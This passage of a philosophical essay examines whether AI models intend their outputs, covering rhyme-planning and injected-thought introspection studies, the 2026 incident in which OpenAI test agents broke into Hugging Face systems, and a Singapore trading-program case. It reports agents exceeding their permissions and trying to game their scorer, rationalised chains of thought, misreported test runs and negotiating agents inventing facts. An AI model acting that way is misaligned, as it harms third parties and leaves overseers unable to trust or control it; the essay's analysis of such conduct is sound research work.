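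It is less clear how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes the Haiku study as qualitative and uses simpler methods to test many models. Its experiments changed the rhyme by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. But *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) got a different result using features like those in the original study. It covers 8,640 lines by models from three publicly downloadable families. Steering at the line break changed how the line began but not its rhyme, which changed only with steering right before the rhyme word. The experiment could have missed an effect that occurs in less than one or two per cent of lines, but not one that reliably changed the rhyme.

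Model size may explain some of the disagreement. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models tested, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters. The studies also used different methods, and a failure to redirect a rhyme may mean that the researchers did not find the right features. The evidence so far supports the claim that some models represent a rhyme in advance, but not that language models in general do.

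### Does the rhyme guide the line?

Even if the represented word causes the ending, it might do so in the wrong way. In Davidson's example, the thought of dropping the man on his rope unnerves a climber and loosens his grip. One popular explanation of why he doesn't let go intentionally is that his movement doesn't adjust to what is needed to drop the man. He wouldn't open his hand wider if the rope were sticky, or undo a safety latch if he noticed that it still tied the rope to his hips. A climber who was deliberately dropping the other man would do both.

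A typical steered line in *Planning or Improvisation?* was "Around the beach he soon found out." The injected word, "around", appeared at the start of the line, while the end still rhymed with the line before. This is much like the climber's case, because the injected state immediately affected what the model wrote but did not guide the line towards a rhyme.

The larger Qwen-3 models did reach the new rhyme, so their case is harder to judge. A poet who has decided to end on "rabbit" will choose earlier words that lead up to it. To test whether the models did this, the researchers took the words a steered model wrote before the new rhyme and gave them to the same model without steering. Without steering, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original middle of the line as from the new one. *Latent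 Planning Emerges with Scale* concludes that the models plan forward to the rhyme but show no strong backward planning, which would mean choosing the words in between to lead to it.

The case for intention is stronger in these models than in the climber, because the state produces the word it represents, and in the right place. But the words in between do little to bring that word about, so the models show little of the means-end order that repeated "Why?" questions bring out in the man at the pump. In a stricter test, an experimenter would write the first few words of the second line, making them as awkward as possible, and see whether the model found a new way to reach the rhyme it had been going to use. The 60% result comes close to this, but the first line was still available to the model, so it may have worked out the rhyme again instead of retaining it.

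### "Did you mean to say that?"

A model might choose its rhymes in advance but be unable to report doing so. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model's answers about what it meant to say depend on its earlier states. He mainly tested Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models.

The model received a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and was told to name the word it thought about while reading it. Before it could reply, Lindsey filled in a reply for it, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually answered that it was an accident. They were right, but anyone reading the conversation could have guessed this, because bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting.

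So Lindsey changed the model's internal state and left the text alone. He recorded the model's activity just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

He then scaled this pattern and added it to the model's activity while it read the sentence about the painting. The model became more likely to say it had meant to say "bread", and it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

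There are several duller explanations of this result, and Lindsey checked for them:

- Any disturbance might make the model more agreeable. He therefore planted the concept of a random other word for comparison, and counted only the effect that went beyond this.
- The planted concept might make "bread" seem sensible at the moment of answering. But planting it later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect.
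- The planting might have replaced the sentence, so that the model seemed to be reading about bread. He therefore tested whether it could still copy the sentence out.

The effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the network. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest falls in the share of replies that called the word an accident, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. Lindsey compared the models on 50 pairs of sentences and words, using the strength and the part of the network that worked best for each model. The results therefore show what the models can do in favourable conditions, but provide little evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use. The scoring was also generous, because a reply did not count as calling the word an accident if the model said that it had meant the word and then took this back, as happened in one of the "bread" conversations.

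### A thought of bread or an intention to say "bread"

Lindsey calls the earlier state an "intention", in quotation marks, and explains it as the model's prediction of its own output. Because the model's predictions determine which words it produces, a prediction about its own next word tends to be self-fulfilling. The philosopher David Velleman proposed that human intentions are expectations of this kind, which come true because the person wants to fulfil them.

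Bratman objected that such a theory counts too many things as intentions. A man who expects to trip over a step may trip because he expects to, but he does not intend to trip. Similarly, a language model that continues a letter full of typing errors will predict more errors and so produce them. If every self-fulfilling prediction were an intention, the model would intend each misspelling, even when instructed to write well.

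It is also possible that Lindsey planted only a thought of bread. The model's task was to say what word it thought about, so thinking of bread and being about to say "bread" were almost the same. An experimenter could separate them by asking the model for a word unrelated to its thoughts. If planting the concept still led the model to accept "bread" as its own, it would be checking what it had been thinking of, not what it had been about to say.

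In either case, Lindsey put the word there himself, so the planted concept did not produce it and the model's claim to have meant it was false. The false claim does not show that the model lacks anything people have, because a person could make the same mistake. If someone slipped a loaf into the shopper's basket and wrote "bread" on his list while he wasn't looking, he might well tell his wife that he had meant to buy it. The experiment does show that something in the model plays the part of the list, because tampering with it changes the model's answer.

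### Noticing that something is odd

In another test, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials, which is the study's best-known figure. None of the publicly released models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection.

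Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With injection at the most effective layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of its usable replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model did so when nothing was injected. But even at the best layer for naming the thought, Qwen named it correctly only 13.9% of the time and Llama 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of cases, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but often have to guess what.

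Some of these apparent detections may not be real. With one setting that gave good results, Qwen also said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It agreed in 16.3% of its coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own injected thoughts more often than it agreed to either of these claims, so part of the effect still needs explaining, but less than the headline figures suggest.

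In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. They find that the ability comes mostly from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models also detect about 50% more injections when researchers remove the internal patterns associated with refusing requests, so a model's denials may understate what it can detect. Lindsey is a co-author, so this work is not an independent check on his.

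A bare sense that something is odd could not explain the answers about "bread", which depended on whether the planted concept matched the word. Lindsey suggests that part of the network checks how well a word fits the activity that came before it. The model would not need to know what the concept was for this check to work. Lederman and Mahowald's findings therefore fit with his, although none of their four experiments involved asking a model whether it meant to say something.

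### Reasons that leave out the cause

Anscombe's "Why?" calls for a reason, unlike the question about "bread", which needs only a yes or a no. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is often a poor guide to what produced the answer, even though it looks like the kind of reason Anscombe wanted. *What's the plan?* cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others in which models that had been biased towards wrong answers frequently wrote explanations rationalising them. It adds that a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others extends this finding to newer models trained to reason at length.

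Suppose every example question in a prompt has (A) as its correct answer. A model then answers (A) to a new question about football, where (A) is wrong, and writes a paragraph about the rules of the game. If it would have answered (B) without the pattern, then the pattern changed its answer, but the paragraph doesn't mention the pattern. *What's the plan?* points out that the model must already have had the answer when it began to rationalise. So the paragraph may well be a means to an end, as the words before a rhyme would be if the model chose them to lead up to it. But the end is to arrive at (A), while the paragraph reads as an attempt to find the right answer.

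Lindsey notes that models also sometimes describe their own calculations incorrectly. A model might say that it added two numbers by carrying the one, the textbook method, when its network did something else. Coding agents' final reports sometimes describe tests that never ran, so models can be wrong even about actions that a log records.

People leave out causes too. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential 1977 account that people make up much of what they say about their own mental processes after the event. But a person who does not know how she added two numbers can still know that she was adding them. The football case is more serious because the missing cause bears on what the model's aim was, not just on how the model carried it out.

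Written reasoning can still guide an answer. When a model solves a long problem in steps, the later steps often depend on the earlier ones, and the text then works like a plan. Researchers can test for this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the text helped produce the answer, but if the answer stays the same however the steps are changed, the text is closer to an account of the answer that played no part in producing it.

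### What a machine could mean by "I"

One might object that these experiments are beside the point, because a machine could not mean anything by "I meant to say that". Lynne Rudder Baker argued for something close to this in her 1981 paper "Why Computers Can't Act". Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out her argument roughly as follows:

1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to form intentions.
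2. To form intentions, it must have a first-person perspective that nothing else can replace.
3. No machine can have such a perspective.
4. Therefore, no machine can be an agent.

The second premise comes from Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do A is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do A". Baker argued that no name or description can replace this "I". Oedipus can sensibly demand that someone find the killer of Laius, because he does not know that he is the killer. For the third premise, she argued that a computer only transforms its input according to rules, and that no amount of third-person information compels anyone to draw a first-person conclusion. Even if Oedipus read a complete file that named Oedipus as the killer, he could conclude "it was me" only if he already knew that he was Oedipus.

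Baker concluded from this that a computer cannot lie, promise or assert anything, because all three require intentions. On her view, a model that produced the words "I meant to say bread" would not be making a claim, even a false one.

Berkich first attacks the premise about intention. Davidson's account requires only that a desire and a matching belief cause the action in the right way, and it does not mention "I". Baker could answer that the person must at least believe that she herself will get what she wants by acting as she does. Berkich replies that this belief has to be about her, but she need not think of herself as "I". His example is a caveman called Thog, who climbs a tree when he sees a sabre-toothed tiger and would probably be caught if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree".

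Baker herself later moved in this direction. She distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which requires a concept of oneself, from a rudimentary one, which infants and dogs also have. A dog that wants a bone and digs where it buried one reasons from its own point of view, without thinking of itself as the one reasoning.

Berkich also criticizes her picture of programming, which he compares to a toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disc. Real machines can collect information that their programmers never had, learn from trial and error, and even write other programs. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity got their destinations from mission control, but they made their own maps and chose their own routes. He admits that this is intention "of the crudest sort", and that it still has to be shown that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all.

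His reply about intention is the more convincing of the two. A rover's camera can supply facts that no programmer knew, but Baker could say that these are still third-person facts. Marking the rover on a map does not give it the thought "this is me". The best answer to her is that the mark controls the rover's own wheels, much as the dog's memory of the bone controls the dog's own paws. The mark therefore represents the rover for the rover's own use, without any concept of a self. That would satisfy Berkich's reading of Davidson and perhaps Baker's later idea of a rudimentary perspective, but it would not satisfy Castañeda.

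A language model's use of the word "I" doesn't show whether it has even this much, since its training text is full of people saying "I". In a more useful check, Lederman and Mahowald injected a thought into a model and asked it whether another model had received one. At many of the layers they tried, the model answered yes as often about the other model as about itself, so its answers did not depend on which model the question was about. At other layers, it answered yes more often about itself. Lindsey's test with "bread" also suggests a rudimentary kind of self-reference, because the model's answer depended on its own earlier activity, which nobody could find by reading the conversation.

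### The shopper's list or the detective's

Like the shopper's list, the features that Lindsey and colleagues found at the line break are in place before the model writes the line, and changing them changes what it writes. If a language model has anything like an intention about its own words, that intention is more likely to be a state of this kind than anything the model says later.

If Lindsey is right, the model reports what it meant to say by comparing a word already on the page with a trace of its earlier state. That makes it more like a detective who has seen the shopper's list than like the shopper, who doesn't find out that he is buying butter by comparing his basket with his list. The detective can tell which purchases were mistakes, but she will be wrong about the shopper if somebody has altered the list. When the model explains its reasons at length, it often does worse, and writes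 what a detective might write if she had seen only the basket.

Some of the model's behavior does resemble the shopper's. When "bread" does not match its earlier state, the model says the word was an accident, and so faults what it did, as the shopper would. Lindsey also notes that Claude models are fairly good at spotting words that someone has inserted into their responses and at steering away from them, which is a little like taking the margarine back to the shop. But developers have reason to train for this, because people use such insertions to bypass a model's safeguards, and a detective trained to spot planted goods could do the same.

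Some philosophers would say that the comparison is unfair, because people also rely on inference to know what they are doing. Sarah Paul holds that people infer what they are doing from their knowledge of what they intend, so quickly that they don't notice the inference. Peter Carruthers holds that people understand their own actions the same way they understand other people's, only with far more information. If either is right, a model's reports differ from a person's mainly in how reliable they are, and this difference could shrink as models improve. If Anscombe is right, even more reliable inference would not give a model practical knowledge.

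On present evidence, the model's reports are much closer to the detective's list than to the shopper's. An experiment could look for reports of the shopper's kind by asking a model to name its rhyme before it writes the line, then suppressing that word's features halfway through. If the model went back and rewrote the line to end with the word it had named, it would be treating its answer as the shopper treats his list. If it instead said it had meant the new word all along, it would be changing its report to match what it had written, as the detective does when he crosses out "butter" and writes "margarine".

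## Agents whose motives were investigated after a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. Several groups then tried to work out why, and could examine both what the agents wrote and what they did over several days.

### What METR concluded

The most detailed study of the agents' motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another.

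The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer, the automatic system that decides whether an agent has passed its task, and less by a wish to steal answers. To estimate how common each motive was, they had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records, 25 had taken on an assignment from another agent or a share of divided work, and 21 wanted to help the others. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

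METR's word "seemed" is appropriate, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully and could not rule out having been misled by the model that made them. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions.

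### Answers they already had

The agents' actions are better evidence than this count. Early on, they worked out how to produce the required answer to any of their tasks, and they could have stopped there if they had wanted only the answer. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had found the answer in a forbidden way. They warned newcomers not to look at the answer, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked.

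This comes close to the test of fixing an outcome and watching for a change in behaviour. The agents had the answer and kept going, so they must have wanted more than the answer. They might have wanted a worked solution that reached it in the permitted way, but many of them were already confident that their task had no such solution.

The agents' belief about the scorer was false, because OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts. An observer would have needed to know what the agents believed, and not just how the scoring really worked, to make sense of their efforts. Their behaviour fits Davidson's pairing of a want with a belief, which is a better reason to ascribe an aim to them than their own statements that they have one.

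The agents' aim is clearer in their long effort to get past the scorer than in the break-in. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Many just hoped to find something interesting to share with the others.

### Harm, permission and cheating

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents recognised that what they were doing was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. These findings contradict an early report in Fortune (2026), which said in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. They do not contradict Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted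 in the same report, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

An agent can know that it is exceeding its permissions without wanting to cause damage. Any damage to Hugging Face would then be a side effect, like the deaths in Anscombe's pump story.

OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day as METR's, describes the agents as trying to cheat "by finding the solutions online" and treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal those solutions. According to both reports, the agents wanted to pass their tasks and were willing to cheat. The reports differ on what the agents hoped to find, and OpenAI hedges less than METR. If OpenAI is right, hiding the solutions better might have removed the reason for the attack, but if METR is right, telling the agents how the scorer worked might have helped more.

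A shorter statement, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This compares the agents' actions with the goals OpenAI had set, but leaves open what the agents were aiming at, or whether they were aiming at anything.

### An aim or a habit

If the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to get a passing score, they should stop trying to break in once they have what they need. An experimenter could give some agents a full description of the scorer, give others a worked solution, and give the rest neither. If only the agents given the description stopped trying to break in, METR would be right about what they were looking for.

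Alternatively, training may have given the agents a habit of probing any system they could reach, without any aim. OpenAI found that training had rewarded such behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software found a way to copy the original instead and received the reward. This kind of cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the main model behind the attack.

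An agent that was rewarded for a behaviour may still have an aim in doing it. A learner driver may check her mirrors at first because her instructor praises her for it, and later because she wants to see what is behind her. One way to tell a habit from an aim is to check whether the behaviour continues when it serves no purpose. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. So the agents mostly turned to one another when the permitted route had failed, which is evidence against a habit they would follow in any circumstances.

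This evidence does not count against a simpler explanation, that the agents follow the rule "when stuck, try every available system". To test for that rule, an experimenter could give stuck agents access to two systems, one that might hold information about the scorer and one that obviously could not. Agents trying to understand the scorer would mostly leave the useless system alone, while agents only following the rule would try both. The model that read METR's 100 transcripts tagged 44 of the agents as exploring opportunistically, so the answer might differ from agent to agent.

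Training records could also help. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR's investigation did not cover these questions. A gradual rise in the behaviour during training would show where it came from, but investigators could learn whether an aim now guides it only by changing the agents' circumstances.

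### A misread instruction

METR's findings count against the alternative explanation that the agents misunderstood what they were allowed to do. It found that their instructions were clear. The agents had to use one particular weakness in the target software and would fail if they used anything else. It also found no agent that had concluded that the attack was part of the task.

But once the agents reached the message board, they received requests from other agents, and they may have treated these as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings. An experimenter could test whether the agents had misunderstood by interrupting them just before they joined an attack and asking whether the user had authorised it. Agents that had misread their instructions would say yes, and telling them that messages from other agents carried no authority should be enough to stop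 them. If agents said no and joined the attack anyway, a misunderstanding would not explain what they did.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products, which suggests that the behaviour is far from fixed. However, OpenAI changed both at once, so the result doesn't show that clearer instructions alone would have been enough.

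Some of these experiments may no longer be possible on the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident. METR's investigators could read its transcripts but could not question it or run it again.

### A familiar role

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two co-authors proposed that we understand what language models say as role play. A model that has learned from human writing can continue the part of a helpful assistant, a pirate or a criminal, depending on the text so far. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues use this idea to argue against claims that models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals people did not want them to have. They compare the model to an accomplished actor. If an actor's character betrays his friends on stage, we learn nothing about the actor's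 own desires or what he will do after the play.

The tone of the July messages might support this explanation. Agents reacted to finding one another with "OH MY GOD!", spoke of "the collective" and urged one another to sacrifice themselves. They may have picked up a familiar story about a band of hackers and continued it. To check, an experimenter could keep the tasks, tools and scorer the same but change the story, for example by presenting everything as routine bookkeeping. If the agents were playing hackers, their behaviour should change with the story, whereas if they wanted to pass, it should depend on what would get them a pass.

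There is already some evidence against the hacker version. OpenAI reports that in May an agent completing a spreadsheet tried to get around its restrictions when it could not open the files it needed, and few people would call that a hacker story. A defender could answer that the agent was playing a broader role, perhaps a resourceful problem-solver who never gives up. But such a role includes an aim, and in July that aim would have guided several days of work with real effects on another company.

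The comparison with an actor also assumes that someone is behind the character. The actor has his own desires, such as to be paid and to go home after the show, which we can contrast with the character's. Summerfield and colleagues say that a model has no single identity behind its roles. If so, the model may have no other desires to contrast with the role's aim. The comparison is still a good reason to doubt that the aim will last once the role changes.

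### What went wrong with the apes

The title of *Lessons from a Chimp* refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Many researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for the same from his chimpanzee Nim, recorded and counted what Nim signed. He found that trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs, and that Nim repeated signs such as "give", "orange" and "eat" until someone gave him the orange.

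Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that much research on scheming repeats these mistakes. They make four criticisms:

- It relies on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing.
- It often lacks control conditions. One study counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to hack the game, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. It might also have been playing badly.
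- It lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming. A model that has orders both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between them. If it wavered in the same way between two desserts, nobody would be alarmed.
- It describes the results in terms that the experiments do not justify. One paper uses the word "pretending" or a related form 137 times, although it is unclear what pretending would be for a system with no identity of its own.

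One objection is that models state their schemes openly in their written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues find this suggestive, but reply that such reasoning may only partly reflect what produced the behaviour. Others argue that the danger is so great that researchers should accept weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that this invites groupthink and damages the credibility of the whole field. They accept that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, since AI systems are improving quickly and chimpanzees were not.

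Another objection is that a model that can scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to. One reply is that there is some risk, but of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. The July agents were not fully compliant, since they had clear instructions and recognised that they were exceeding them.

METR's investigation avoids some of the four criticisms. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, and METR counted motives and messages instead of relying on a few striking quotations. But the investigation had no control group, and a language model interpreted the agents' words much as Nim's trainers interpreted his signs. A sceptic could reasonably ask METR to have people classify a random sample of the transcripts without knowing how the model had classified them.

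The comparison with Nim is less damaging to the claim that the agents had an aim. On Terrace's explanation, Nim was not forming sentences, but he did want the orange. Summerfield and colleagues liken his signing to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that its designers did not intend. The agents may similarly have been trying one thing after another to pass, without the hidden long-term goals that "scheming" suggests.

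### When people say "intentionally"

Investigators and readers also have their own habits in using the word "intend". In a study of these habits published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a New York park about a company chairman who learns that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit, and he starts the programme. Of the people who heard this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. Others heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of them said he helped the environment intentionally.

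In both stories the change to the environment is a side effect, so people's answers must depend partly on whether the change is good or bad. Likewise, because the harm to Hugging Face was bad, someone who hears about the break-in may say the agents caused it intentionally, even if she knows nothing about what they were trying to do.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used a similar story to compare machines with people. In the story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The story had 12 versions. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The weather then made the pollution either serious or harmless. Each of the 513 American participants read one version and rated statements about Jarvis from 1 to 7.

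Participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the human or the company did. When Jarvis knew, they agreed more strongly that he wanted to pollute the groundwater, but average agreement stayed below the middle of the scale for all three. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, and less than they blamed the robot when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when an accident does harm, people look for a human who is really responsible.

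Stuart and Kneer tested whether participants were speaking loosely when they said the robot "knew" by offering them four wordings side by side, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". People did not favour the weaker wordings for the robot, which is some evidence that they were not speaking loosely. But the story had already included the words "Jarvis knows this" and described the robot as able to take its own decisions, so participants may simply have accepted what they read. With only about 43 people for each version, the study could also have missed modest differences between the robot and the human.

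Stuart and Kneer also asked whether Jarvis polluted the water intentionally, but their main analysis covers only knowledge and desire, so it doesn't show whether Knobe's pattern holds for robots. They warn that people who ascribe mental states to machines may be mistaken. Even if nine out of ten people said that the July agents intended to break into Hugging Face, that would only show how people use the word "intend". Someone would still have to find out whether the agents would have stopped if OpenAI had told them how the scorer worked.

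## Trading programs before a Singapore court

Judges have to decide the case in front of them, even when researchers could wait for better evidence about what a program was trying to do. The result often depends on what someone knew or intended. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts that computer programs had made around midnight without any person knowing.

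### A sale at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers could trade cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, keeping offers open so that others could always buy and sell. It did this with a program that took prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, traded on Quoine's exchange with a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself.

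Boonen's program worked out its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. With too few offers it would have stopped working, so he gave it a "deep price" to fall back on, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin. Events then went as follows:

1. On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords for several of its systems but forgot to update its market-making program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped making new offers. The warning that should have reported the fault was off.
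2. Over the next six days, the exchange gradually ran out of offers.
3. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine might be unable to repay it. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.
4. B2C2's program had too few offers to work from, so it offered ether at or just below the deep price. Once these were the cheapest offers left, the exchange matched them with the two customers' orders.

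In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, because the exchange's terms said that a completed order was irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had bought by mistake. The court rejected this defence by four judges to one and held that Quoine had broken its contract.

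### What the programmer knew

In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew it. A judge can also set a contract aside if the other party didn't know about the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. A mistake about the circumstances alone does not make a contract void. The Singapore Court of Appeal illustrated this with an English case from 1871 about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats, thinking they were old. If he merely believed that the oats were old, he had to take them, even if the farmer knew he was wrong. He could refuse them only if he thought the farmer was promising him old oats and the farmer knew he thought so.

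The majority held that the two customers were likewise mistaken only about the circumstances. The customers had assumed that the exchange would not break down, but the programs had traded on exactly the terms they were supposed to. This was almost enough to decide the case, but the majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case a mistake about circumstances could count under the second rule.

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, but if that settled the question, a company could exploit any mistake as long as it traded by computer. The majority assumed that the program itself knew nothing, and asked what the programmer knew. The trial judge had compared trading software with a kitchen blender. To find out why a blender is running, we ask the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on, but with trading software we have to ask the programmer, who made it work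 as it did.

The majority relied on the fact that Boonen's program was deterministic, by which it meant that the program always gave the same output for the same input and could not develop responses of its own. Explaining why it offered ether at 10 bitcoin therefore requires asking why Boonen chose that number. The judges also treated what he knew after writing the program as relevant. If he had learned that customers were about to buy by mistake, and had left the program running to profit from it, that would have counted.

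The court then had to decide whether Boonen had set the deep price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and in order to take advantage of this. Under the second rule, it would have been enough that he should have known. The judges accepted that he had not set the price with that knowledge and purpose. He had first used "a very high number", then 50 bitcoin, and finally 10. His main reasons were to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. Profiting from a breakdown was not Boonen's aim, by the same test that separated Bob's aim in burning his garage from the side effects.

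This reasoning seems to favour programmers who don't think very hard. If Boonen had written down every way a sale at 10 bitcoin could happen, he might have noticed that nearly all of them involved somebody's mistake. Judges can partly correct for this by treating someone who deliberately ignores the obvious as if he knew it. Under the second rule, they can also ask what a reasonable programmer would have known.

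### Lord Mance's dissent

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine: "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought the email came too late to show what he knew before the trades, and that a man who had designed his program to exploit such a breakdown would not have reacted this way. Lord Mance, dissenting, considered it the most important document in the case because it showed what a trader would conclude on seeing the trades.

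He proposed to ask whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a fundamental error. If not, a judge should be able to undo them, unless someone else had since bought the bitcoin in good faith. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He objected that the majority's approach required Boonen either to foresee these particular trades or to believe that every sale at the deep price would be a mistake.

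The majority replied that it was artificial to imagine a person checking the trades just before they went through. Both sides had chosen to trade without such a check, and neither had bargained for a right to review the results. Lord Mance answered that better contracts could also guard against most other mistakes, yet judges had developed a law of mistake. He added that judges often ask what a reasonable person would have understood.

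Lord Mance's test is better at undoing trades that no person would have agreed to. But it depends on what a hypothetical observer would have thought, whereas the majority at least asked about a real person's state of mind.

### A price that nobody wrote

The trial judge expected the law to develop as computers replaced people, particularly where a computer was "creating artificial intelligence" and could be said to have a mind of its own. The majority's definition of "deterministic" combines giving the same output for the same input with following responses that a programmer wrote, but a trained program can do the first without the second. A finished network that always makes its top-ranked move is an example. The coin-runner could meet this description, and its developers did not decide that it should run past the coin, so asking them why they made it do so would be pointless. The programmer's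 mind was a good guide in B2C2's case because Boonen had picked the number himself, but a program can be deterministic without its programmer having made such a choice.

Suppose B2C2 had trained a network by rewarding it for profits in simulated markets where the exchange sometimes broke down. The network might learn to raise its price 250-fold whenever other offers disappeared. Its developers could truthfully say that they didn't know why it had charged 10 bitcoin. A judge following the majority could still ask what they had rewarded, what their tests had shown and whether they had left the network running after seeing the results. But if they had tested it carefully and seen nothing odd, they would have had no relevant knowledge, however good the network was at profiting from breakdowns. Lord Mance's test would apply as before, because it doesn't depend on who chose the price.

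Agents built on language models already make such moves. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) had two agents negotiate a software licence in 100 sessions. One was instructed to keep costs low, among other things, and the other to raise revenue. The agents made up budget limits and costs, although their instructions did not mention such tactics. A firm that used one of these agents would not have intended the lie. But under American agency law, a firm is generally responsible for false statements that its agents make within their authority. The experiment needs an independent check, because Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed it, ran it and made the first evaluation with little human guidance.

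### Purpose, knowledge and companies

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, ranks four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Bob burned down his garage for the insurance money, so getting the money was his purpose. He also knew the fire would destroy Alice's car. If he had only been aware of a serious risk to the car and gone ahead without a good excuse, he would have been reckless. If he had never thought about the car, but a reasonable person would have, he would have been negligent.

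In American tort law, which covers private claims for harm, a person intends a result if it is his purpose or if he knows that it is substantially certain to follow. Bob therefore intended, in the legal sense, to wreck the car, even though wrecking it was only a side effect. The law has a good reason to use this wider meaning, because Alice needs a new car whether or not Bob wanted to destroy the old one.

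Nobody can observe Bob's purpose directly, so a court has to infer it from what he did. If he bought the insurance on Monday, moved his tools out on Tuesday and lit the fire on Wednesday, a jury can reasonably conclude that he wanted the money. The jury reasons much as an experimenter does, and it could be wrong.

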